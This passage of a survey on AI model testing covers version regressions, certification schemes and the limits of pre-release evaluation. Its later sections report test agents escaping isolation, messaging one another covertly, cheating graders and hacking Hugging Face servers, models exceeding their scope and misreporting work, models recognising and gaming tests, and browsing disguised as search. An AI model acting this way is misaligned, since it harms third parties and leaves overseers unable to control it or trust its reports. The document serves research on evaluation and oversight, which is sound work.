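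*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) uses metamorphic relations to compare successive versions of a model. The tool alters labelled examples by fixed rules, such as adding a space, changing capital letters or simulating a typing error. It stores each original with its altered copy, so that every later version gets the same test. It then keeps only the examples that both versions label correctly in their original form, and measures how often each version still passes after the alteration. Without this restriction, the results would mix ordinary mistakes on the originals with sensitivity to the alteration.

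They tried the tool on four versions of a text classifier from the BERT family, a group of older and much smaller language models that label text and do not write it. The second version was retrained on the task, the third was a distilled model, and the fourth stored its weights at 8-bit precision. Ten relations and several data sets gave 81 comparisons. The tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough under its settings to block a release. All 16 came from trivial alterations such as spaces, capitals and typing errors.

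In the clearest case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share that passed after the tool inserted extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. A developer looking only at accuracy would have missed the decline. The old version was weak, though, since guessing among the test's three labels would score about 33%, so this was not much like updating a product that people already use.

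Distillation caused the most flags and quantisation only one, but a single chain of four small models is weak evidence about either technique. The reports seem usable, since seven of the eight engineers and researchers in a trial correctly identified the relation that had blocked the release.

Other researchers already run metamorphic tests on large language models, mostly on one model at a time. Using these tests to compare versions is straightforward if the model chooses from a short list of labels. With longer replies, the tester first has to decide what counts as the same answer.

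### Code, output contracts and release gates

Computer code avoids much of this difficulty, because a tester can run it. *ReCatcher* gives two models the same Python programming tasks and compares their code in three ways. It runs the code against unit tests, which supply an input and check the output. It uses other tools to check the code, without running it, for syntax errors, missing imports, duplicated passages and confusing names. Finally, it measures how efficiently the code runs. An older tool called RETAIN mainly compares the wording of replies, which is a poor guide for code because two programs can look different and do the same thing.

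The tasks came from two public collections, HumanEval+ for short algorithmic problems and BigCodeBench for more practical work. The open models were versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and the fine-tuned and merged variants were the ones people had downloaded most. These were the worst regressions:

| Update | What got worse | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on data from other programming languages | Syntax errors | up to 12% |
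| Merging with Llama 2, a general-purpose model | Logical correctness, among other aspects | up to 18% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | Missing declarations and imports | up to 50% |
| GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini | Running time of the generated code | up to 80% |

Readability and ease of maintenance changed little. The figures are the largest drops, so they show what a tester should look for but are weak evidence of what a typical update does. Some drops also matter more than others in practice. A missing import stops a program from running, but a programmer can often add it in seconds, while faulty logic may go unnoticed for months. A customer who moves to GPT-4o-mini to save money may accept slower code.

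To make such decisions in advance, Chishti and colleagues suggest that each firm write a *production contract*, a list of measurable requirements for the model's output. The firm groups its test prompts by what could go wrong, runs each prompt several times and calculates each group's pass rate. A *compatibility gate*, a checkpoint in the release process, stops the update for review if any group misses its threshold, however well the others score. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all JSON output (a format for exchanging data between programs) must be valid, and the code must have no security violations.

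A manual test of the idea covered seven of Anthropic's Claude models, with 25 prompts run three to five times each through the ordinary web interface. Code for passwords and databases was mostly stable from model to model, but structured output was not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript for a task that called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested data. A contract can catch faults like these, which may not show up in a general score.

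Another result shows the limits of such a small trial. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without saying so. But it could just as well have been chance, because a model that passes 90% of the time has about a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

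The thresholds are also hard to set. If a model produces valid JSON 999 times in 1,000, a gate that requires 100% valid output over 100 runs will still block it about one time in ten. A looser gate would let some real regressions through. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition, and that nobody yet has a good way to tell whether a set of prompts covers what matters.

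### Training the new version to keep the old answers

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. The simplest way is to distil the old version into the new one, but the new one then learns the old one's mistakes too. Yan and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to the examples that the old model had got right, so that training strongly favoured keeping those answers and left the new model freer to change the rest.

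Researchers at Apple developed a method of this kind for large language models. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri, Vemulapalli and colleagues study customers who train an adapter for their own task on top of a general model. When the developer replaces the general model, the customer trains a new adapter on it. Some answers that used to be right then become wrong, even if the customer uses the same training procedure. To reduce these negative flips, the researchers train a "compatibility adapter" that draws on both the old and new versions. It reduced them by up to 40%, for example when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, two generations of Meta's models.

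In the example above, a 40% reduction would still leave 30 negative flips. The method also protects only the tasks that somebody chose to train on. It requires access to the weights, so a customer who uses a model through an API usually can't apply it.

Testing against the previous version also requires deciding which old answers to protect. Suppose the old version explained how to pick a lock and the new one refuses. This is a negative flip on a test of helpfulness, but it may be an improvement on a test of refusals. Training the new model to be more like the old one would favour the old answer whether or not it was better.

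### The updates to GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI compares successive versions of its models and publishes some of the results. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August 2025 with the version that replaced it on 3 October. The company had changed the model to respond better to people in distress, and estimated that replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80%. The addendum appeared on 27 October, more than three weeks after people began using the new version.

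A tester comparing Luna models needs to check which version came before. In August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Luna were in use. OpenAI distinguished them by month because the August version went to ChatGPT while the July version stayed in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work. GPT-6 Luna replaced the August version in the free service on 7 October. It scored lower than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, but the company released it anyway.

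The version with shorter answers and more factual errors came three weeks later. Infobae reports that OpenAI showed those errors only in a chart, without exact figures, but gave scores for two benchmarks, HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, where higher is better.

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of health answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
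| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Answers became about 12% shorter, and every health score fell. The drop on the professional questions could be noise, but the drop on MentalHealthBench probably isn't. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's was similar, the 3.05-point gap is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. This is a cautious, unpaired calculation, and a paired one would probably give stronger evidence. The length adjustment should also keep longer answers from scoring better just because they contain more, so shorter answers alone don't fully explain the lower HealthBench score.

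OpenAI therefore knew about the regressions and released the update. It had reason to want less flattery, because in April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users wrote. One person reported that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI explained that it had relied too heavily on immediate feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. Comparing versions by users' ratings would not have helped, because the flattering version might well have won.

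But outsiders can't weigh the benefits of the October update against its drawbacks. Infobae, citing the specialist site Mixed, reports that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery. The update most affects people who use ChatGPT for free or on the cheap Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers get the updated model only after they have used up their allowance of the main one.

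The best defence of the release is that the new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model, so free users were better off than they had been three months earlier. But this defence is too generous as a general rule, because a developer can nearly always find an older version that was worse. Comparing each update only with the version before it can hide a gradual decline, because small losses that each look acceptable can add up. A developer can guard against both problems by comparing every update with the same older version and reporting the results.

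A month earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite decision and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed, becoming more willing to go beyond what a user had asked for and to mislead users about what it had done (Boston 25 News, *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns*, 2026). She also said it was less lazy than earlier models, and described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task gets difficult (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

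Comparison with earlier versions showed that both updates had gains and losses, but OpenAI expected different harms from them. A factual error in a chat can hurt someone who acts on it, while an agent that exceeds its authority can damage systems belonging to people who never chose to use it. It is reasonable to be stricter about the second danger, though OpenAI could not have learned this from a significance test.

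OpenAI fixed some regressions in its next release and accepted others. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's statement that it had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Both models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI released them even though a similar fault was one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1.

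thezvi does not find the similar alignment scores reassuring. He expects tests to become more misleading over time while the demands on models grow, so that a model which only matches its predecessor is losing ground. This is a serious objection to relying on comparisons alone. If the old version was not safe enough for the work people now want to give the new one, finding no regression is little comfort.

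OpenAI seems to accept part of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) announces that the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A comparison with the previous version can be part of that evidence, but the developer also has to show that the previous version was good enough to serve as the standard.

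## The case for certifying models as software services are certified

A safety case still comes from the company that wants to release the model. A hospital or a bank can read the argument but can't repeat most of the tests behind it, and doesn't have time to test every model and online service it buys. In many other trades, an independent body checks the product once for all buyers and signs the result. Marco Anisetti, Claudio Ardagna, Nicola Bena and Ernesto Damiani, computer scientists at the University of Milan, want to extend this arrangement to software that uses machine learning.

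Advocates of certifying models can point to a precedent in software services. Around 2010, firms began building their business processes from services that suppliers ran on the internet. As Anisetti, Ardagna and Damiani observed in *Defining and Matching Test-Based Certificates in Open SOA*, those suppliers might not provide the assurance their customers required. The services also kept changing and combined in ways nobody had fixed beforehand. A firm that uses a language model today is in much the same position. Researchers nevertheless worked out how to issue certificates for such services, keep them up to date and derive one certificate from several others. Machine learning later brought back the same difficulties, and Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) asked "why would you use an application driven by uncertified machine learning?" in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine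 Learning-Based Applications*.

A certificate also has advantages over a developer's own report. The developer doesn't decide what evidence is sufficient. A buyer can compare two products that hold certificates for the same property. A certificate expires, and the certifier can suspend or revoke it before then.

### From the Orange Book to services assembled on demand

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published its criteria for judging the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. An international standard, the Common Criteria, later replaced it and has seven levels of assurance. The lower four require testing, and the upper three require full or partial mathematical verification. *Test-Based Security Certification of Composite Services* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2018) reports 2,224 certified products, 68% of them at the lower four levels. According to the paper,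 mathematical methods deserve more trust but cost more and are poorly suited to systems that change.

A certificate of this kind covers one version of one product. That became a problem when programs began to choose services while running. A travel site, for example, might use one company's payment service for one booking and a competitor's for the next, so a certificate for the site and the first payment service would not cover the next booking. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues write in *A certification-aware service-oriented architecture* that earlier schemes suited only "static and monolithic software".

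ASSERT4SOA, an EU-funded research project, set out to solve this. SAP's *assert4soa advanced security service certificates for soa* (2012) describes the plan, in which an independent authority would issue signed, machine-readable certificates about a service's security. A program that needed a payment service could then check the certificates of several candidates and pick one that met its requirements, without a person reading any documents.

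### What a certificate contains

In the Milan group's scheme, a certification authority first writes a *certification model*, which has three parts:

CM = (p, ToC, E)

Here p is the property to certify. It is a "non-functional" property, such as security or fairness, which describes how well a system behaves rather than which tasks it performs. ToC is the *target of certification*, the exact thing the certificate covers. E is the evidence collection model, which sets out how to gather the evidence, usually as a set of test cases. An accredited laboratory carries out E on the target. If the results support p, the authority signs the certificate.

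Each certified property is narrow. *Machine-Readable Privacy Certificates for Services* (2013) gives the example of a certificate for confidentiality, where the service encrypts data in transit with the DES algorithm and a 112-bit key. The evidence is a set of 130 test cases. The testers group possible inputs that the program should treat alike, then test examples from each group. For a password field, the groups might be valid passwords, invalid ones, and correctly formed ones that belong to nobody. A buyer can learn from this certificate exactly which protection the laboratory checked, but not whether the service is secure in general.

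Much of this work can be automated. In *A test-based security certification scheme for Web services*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2013) generate test cases from a formal model of the service's possible states and what moves it between them. They tried this on a financial service.

### Renewing a certificate after a change

A service provider that had to restart certification after every update would soon give up on it. Anisetti, Ardagna and Damiani (2012) therefore proposed reusing as much of the old evidence as possible in *A low-cost security certification scheme for evolving services*. This resembles regression test selection in ordinary software.

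In the later paper *A semi-automatic and trustworthy scheme for continuous cloud service certification*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues work this out in detail by splitting the certification model into two documents. The authority signs a general *template* for a class of services, such as payment systems. The laboratory and the provider then write an *instance*, which fills in the details for one service. Software can check whether an instance still fits the template, so the authority doesn't have to take part each time something changes.

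When a service changes, its certificate moves from "issued" to "suspended". What happens next depends on how far the change goes:

- If the new version still fits the template, the laboratory reruns only the test cases that involve the changed mechanism.
- If it no longer fits, the laboratory looks for another template that it does fit and tests whatever is new or different.
- If some tests fail but a weaker property still holds, the authority can downgrade the certificate without new testing.
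- If none of this works, certification starts again from the beginning.

The paper's example is ENGpay, an online payment system from the Italian company Engineering Ingegneria Informatica. The card industry requires payment systems to encrypt cardholder data in transit, and ENGpay's three services do this with HTTPS, the protocol that also protects ordinary websites. When one of the services gets a new version of OpenSSL, the software that does the encrypting, the laboratory needs to retest HTTPS only on that service.

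Suppose the certificate is based on 60 test cases, 20 for each service, and the old version passed them all. The laboratory reruns 20 tests, and the new version passes 18. The other 40 results still count, so the total is 58 out of 60, or about 97%. This exceeds the 90% that the paper's sample rule requires, so the authority can reinstate the certificate after a third of the original testing.

Reusing old results can hide failures in the changed service. In the same example, the service could fail 6 of its 20 tests under that rule and keep the certificate, because 54 passes out of 60 is exactly 90%. The authority would do better to apply the threshold to each service separately, which the scheme allows.

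Templates can also change. When researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, an authority using this scheme could have added a test for it to the template. Every certificate based on that template would then have been suspended until the service passed the new test. AI developers would probably benefit most from copying this part of the scheme. A newly discovered jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and each company currently decides for itself whether to test for it.

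In the automatic check, exhaustively comparing an instance with a template takes time that grows with the factorial of the number of test sequences, so the researchers use shortcuts. In trials on artificial examples, one shortcut took about half a second and recognised 86% of the valid instances in a set of medium difficulty. It never accepted an invalid instance, so its mistakes would cause some needless retesting but would not let a faulty certificate through.

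### Inferring a property from the parts

Services can also be combined, and testing every possible combination would be impractical. The Milan group addressed this problem in a 2013 paper, *Security Certification of Composite Services*, and developed the work in the 2018 article. There, the authority issues a *virtual certificate* for the combined service without testing it. Software uses the certificates of the parts to work out what the combined service should be able to guarantee.

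Suppose a flight-booking site passes data from a payment service to a storage service. The payment service is certified to encrypt stored data using DES with a 112-bit key, and the storage service is certified to do so using AES with a 128-bit key. By default, the site as a whole is certified only for the strongest property that both certificates imply, which here is that it encrypts stored data, with no algorithm or key length specified. Data might still travel between the services unencrypted, since neither certificate covers transmission.

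Experts can also write rules for particular combinations of components, some of which have a property that neither component has alone. Suppose one component reliably establishes who a user is and another detects any tampering with messages. If nobody can forge the link between users and their actions, the combination provides non-repudiation, meaning users can't later deny what they did.

The evidence is virtual too. The software joins existing test cases end to end, matching an output from the first service with an input of the same class for the second. Anisetti and colleagues concede that the result deserves less trust than a fresh certification of the combined service, but they accept this because fresh certification is impractical when a provider can replace a component at any time. They also assume that customers prefer a certificate from a trusted authority to none. That may well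 be true, but such a preference is not evidence that the combined service is secure.

### The revision for machine learning

By 2023 the group had concluded that no existing scheme for certifying systems could be adapted to machine learning as it stood. Their article lists four obstacles.

Certification used to target a list of components with unambiguous behaviour, and a learned model doesn't fit that description. Properties such as fairness and robustness have no agreed definitions, and their meaning depends on how someone checks them. A robustness certificate, for instance, has to specify how the tester creates the attacks. Testing the finished program from outside may also be insufficient, because its behaviour comes from the training data. Anisetti and colleagues compare examining the data to assessing a programmer's experience and skills, which traditional certification never did. An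 application may also contain several learned components, some with others nested inside, and the evidence for all of them has to fit together.

They divide the certification model into three parts to deal with the first three obstacles. The parts cover the training data, the training process and the model in operation, and each has its own property, target and way of collecting evidence.

They demonstrate this on a program that detects malware from a computer's performance measurements, using a deep learning model trained on both real and synthetic data. The property is robustness against attackers who alter those measurements to hide what their software is doing. Recall, in the last row of the table, is the share of malware samples the detector catches.

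| Evidence about | What the tester looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Samples that an attacker had planted to mislead the model | Pass: there were none |
| Training process | Two techniques that make models harder to deceive, randomised smoothing and adversarial training | Fail: the developers used neither |
| Model in operation | Recall above 0.95 on altered malware | Fail: recall was 0 |

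The detector classified every altered sample as harmless. The researchers acknowledge that testing the model alone would have been enough to reject it, but they argue that the other evidence helps explain the failure, because it shows that the developers left out the usual defences. This explanation is plausible and gives the developers something to fix, but a single example doesn't establish the cause. To do that, someone would have to retrain the detector with those two defences and attack it again.

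The process check also establishes only that the developers used a technique, not that they used it well. The article allows an authority to issue a separate certificate for each of the three kinds of evidence, so the detector could hold a certificate for the robustness of its training data while missing every piece of disguised malware. A buyer who read only the word "robustness" would be badly misled, so a single certificate that requires the model to pass in operation seems much safer.

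### Extensions to language models

Language models make each obstacle larger, and researchers have begun to adapt the scheme. Bena (2025) describes a first version of a catalogue that lists which checks to run for a given property and at which stage of an AI system's life.

The fullest proposal so far is *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026). The scheme uses evidence on four things: the original training, the adaptation to a task, the model's inputs and outputs in use, and whatever the model produces, such as a computer program. The authority describes a set of *compatible behaviours*, any of which would be consistent with the property, instead of one expected output for each test.

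Their example is an application that writes deployment files, which tell a cloud system how to run a service. The laboratory asks for a service that stays available when something breaks. If the model proposes several copies of the service without a load balancer, the laboratory checks that the file includes a way to route traffic to the copies, regular health checks and a rule for restarting failed copies. If the model proposes a load balancer, the laboratory checks that it has a minimum and a maximum number of copies. Both designs can earn the certificate, so the laboratory needs to know what a good answer must achieve but not which design the model will propose.

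This improves on comparing outputs with a stored answer, and it suits testing after an update, when the new version may solve the same problem differently. It works here because a deployment file has a structure that software can inspect. For essays or medical advice, testers often use another language model as a judge. Bena and colleagues point out that such judges are unreliable and that their judgments change with things like the order of the options. Testers would also need to assess the judge, presumably with another judge.

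Certification is also difficult because outsiders can only guess at the details of how closed models such as GPT-4 were originally trained. A few open models, such as StarCoder2, come with complete information, but the researchers say that even then the training data are too large to assess. The researchers' example gets around this by offering two routes to a certificate. One uses evidence about the original training and the adaptation. The other uses evidence about the adaptation, the model in use and the finished file, so a laboratory can follow it without seeing how the developer trained the underlying model. The first route doesn't test what the model produces, and the malware detector shows why it is risky to certify a model without such a test.

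*Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language in which a tester describes a large family of prompts as a graph. The software then draws random prompts from that family, each independent of the others, so the tester can estimate how often the model would fail on the whole family. Suppose a model answers 300 random prompts without an unacceptable reply. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with roughly 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts. A second laboratory would draw different prompts but should arrive at a similar bound.

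The bound covers only the family of prompts the tester described, which may not resemble what people ask. It also offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If a model fails on 0.5% of the family, a person who sends 100 of those prompts has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Lumos* provides specifications for privacy and for models that interpret images in self-driving cars, both narrower than "safe" or "reliable".

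There is also some practical experience with testing, though not yet with certification. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a Singapore-based project that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested complete applications, because the foundation thought too much existing work focused on the underlying models. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal use, and most had a person checking the output. The project shows that outside firms can do this kind of work for a particular bank or hospital, but not that they could do it for a model with millions of users.

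### Five assumptions

The original scheme depends on five assumptions, all of which a payment service can come close to meeting.

| Assumption | How a payment service meets it |
|---|---|
| The property is checkable | Either the service encrypts card data or it doesn't |
| The target has clear boundaries | The provider can list every operation and mechanism that the certificate covers |
| The evidence is repeatable | A second laboratory that sends the same input gets the same result |
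| Changes are traceable | A new version of OpenSSL affects the tests that use HTTPS and no others |
| The whole follows from its parts | Rules derive a combined property from two certificates |

The Milan group itself doubts that the first three assumptions hold for machine learning. According to the 2026 paper, a language model's robustness may mean that it copes with typing errors, that it resists jailbreaks, or that the code it writes is robust. An application built on a language model may give different outputs from one run to the next, so nobody can fully define its behaviour in advance. The researchers believe they can repair these assumptions by including the method of checking in the definition of each property and by accepting a range of behaviours.

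Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena had doubts about tracing changes even in ordinary services. Their paper *Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes* says that current methods of renewal rest on "strong assumptions". These methods plan retesting inaccurately because they use fixed models of a system that has since changed. Bena still wants to retest only where and when it is necessary, rather than certify everything again at each change. On machine learning, the 2023 article says that certification must follow a model as it changes and should even guide those changes. But it gives no method for deciding which evidence remains valid after retraining. Without one, the laboratory has to repeat every test, and renewal costs about as much as the full testing it was meant to avoid. This view therefore depends on whether small changes to a model have small effects.

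The 2023 article suggests that existing methods may work in some cases for deriving the whole from its parts, and it leaves the rest for future research.

The first two assumptions are harder to meet for a model without a fixed purpose. The malware detector has one job, so every buyer cares about its recall on altered malware, but the certifier of a general-purpose model has to choose among countless properties. Making the test part of the property keeps each certificate precise but can confuse buyers. For example, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute got opposite results when they tested whether GPT-6 Astra attacks things outside its assignment. Under the Milan group's approach, the two tests would define different properties, and Astra might earn a certificate for one and not the other, even though both could easily be labeled "stays within its assignment".

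The boundaries of the target are just as hard to define. If a certificate covers only the weights, it omits the system prompt, tools and filters, which strongly affect what the model does. If it covers a product such as ChatGPT, it may go out of date within weeks. The 2026 scheme includes chatbots and standalone models as one of its three types of application, but its detailed examples have a definite task, such as writing deployment files or driving a car.

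The scheme therefore suits a firm's own application much better than the underlying model. A bank that uses a language model to answer mortgage questions can say what the application must do, which documents it reads and what it must never disclose, and a laboratory can turn that into a certification model. The difficulty returns when the developer updates the underlying model. If 200 firms hold certificates for applications built on it, all 200 certificates are suspended at once, and each firm needs its tests repeated in full. Snapshots would help, because each firm could keep using the old version and renew when its laboratory had time, but only until the developer retired that version.

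## The case that tests before release cannot settle whether a model is safe

Full testing, comparison with the old version and certification all place the decisive check before a model goes on sale. Some researchers, including several who run such checks, doubt that any test at that point can show that a model is safe. They don't want to abolish testing, but they argue that a model can do harm before its release, that it may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that people will use it in ways no tester tried. Government testers have conceded part of this. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, described the science as too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe.

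### Harm before the release date

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Cars, by contrast, can be crash-tested before sale because they mainly endanger the people who will use them. Thieves may copy the model's weights, employees may misuse it in secret, or the model may act on its own to pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines. This last risk could arise as early as training. A test that comes after months of internal use is too late to prevent any of these harms. METR compares the situation to research on dangerous pathogens, where society requires strict security long before there is a product.

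Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can end the risk from using a model internally by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them.

Eighteen months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before.

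OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and meant them to work separately. They found ways around both restrictions and left one another messages in a shared software store. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones. Agents that were stuck then searched other companies' systems for answers. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By the end, they had run their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

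Much of this effort could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they had read online that the grading software also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this.

OpenAI had warnings before this. One of its teams saw an agent using the message store in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by unintended routes, which may have reinforced that behavior.

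The incident strongly supports METR's argument. The harm came from the kind of test that is supposed to prevent it, and a rule requiring a full set of tests before release would not have helped, because OpenAI planned no release. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not confined to one company.

Supporters of testing can fairly reply that a better-isolated test would have done no harm, but isolation gets harder as models improve. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, makes this point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He thinks tighter isolation and monitoring help but don't solve the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than the people who built the container. Testers also face pressure to make tests less contained. One testing firm wanted to build a harder hacking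 test, which required unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An AI company suggested letting its model look for new ones on the open internet instead.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concludes that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" and wants outside testing during training. OpenAI has gone part of the way by requiring its Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them and by restricting that use for an initial period. This addresses METR's complaint about untested internal use, but it can't remove the risk during training, because a model has to exist and be able to act before anyone can test it.

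### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. A model may also act more carelessly in a test than it would in use, because it takes the test for a harmless exercise.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. They can ask a model whether a finished transcript came from a test, or search the tested model's chain of thought for statements that it is being tested. They can also look for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, measured by statements in the chain of thought, had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan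 and colleagues applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

| Material | Transcripts classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
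| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows that GPT-5.2 could tell nearly every test from real use when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model was considering this while it worked. Written reasoning is better evidence of that, but probably undercounts it, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer. Recognising a maths exam is fairly harmless. The figures for scheming matter more, because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well during a test.

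Newer models produce more statements that they are being evaluated. In Apollo's tests, 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples contained such a statement, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the share was 50.6%.

The hardest part is establishing whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. OpenAI uses *oversight gaming* to mean that a model reasons about its oversight and then appears to act on that reasoning in a way that spoils the test. A second model judges whether this has happened by reading the first model's chain of thought, but OpenAI acknowledges that this method can't prove the reasoning caused the behaviour.

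AISI faced the same difficulty when Astra attacked outside targets in a simulated hacking exercise. The result would be less worrying if Astra did so only because it had correctly recognised the simulation. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their assignments. A model's stated belief that its environment is simulated is therefore poor reassurance. AISI is running further experiments.

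### Use that no tester saw

Nearly all testing assumes that the model won't change after it is tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the present sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Users' conversations don't change the weights, so a test result remains valid until the developer updates the model. Under *continual learning*, the weights would change as people used the model, and the version in use after six months would not be the one that passed the tests.

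In the article's example, a programming assistant learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses a request, some users explain that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns to comply when users give this explanation, although nobody has attacked it or decided to weaken its refusals. Meanwhile, security researchers teach it about software flaws, so it becomes more able to do harm as it becomes less likely to refuse.

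Repeating the tests constantly would not fully solve this, because the model could learn from the tests too and get better at passing them. The article proposes setting measurable limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, evaluating the model again when it exceeds them, and logging what it has learned. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but acknowledges that no mature tools for this exist yet.

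It also concedes that continual learning at scale has not reached the most advanced models, so its argument is about a likely future. The case for the same conclusion today rests on changes around the model. AISI lists new tools, longer inputs and access to fine-tuning among the changes that may call for another test. Outsiders can also find new ways to extend what a model can do. A program published a month after release may let users do things with the model that its testers never saw, even if the developer changes nothing.

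### Replaying real conversations

The best reply to the worries about awareness and later use is deployment simulation, one of the methods OpenAI used on Astra. It has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, removes identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old model's.
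3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Graders, which are language models with fixed instructions, count how often each listed kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the rates.

The researchers have model X continue conversations that people had with model Y, and they write r(X → Y) for the rate of a behavior in these simulated replies. They forecast that r(X), the rate once X is in use, will equal r(X → Y). For example, if 20 of 100,000 simulated replies falsely claim to have used a tool, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 in real use.

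Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the software after that model's release. For earlier models, they ran the test retrospectively, on releases whose outcomes were already recorded.

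The forecasts were usually about the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. In 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13.

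The simulation had more difficulty beating a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2, so "no change" was a good guess. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. That is encouraging, but a developer finds out which rates have changed that much only after release.

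The worst error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

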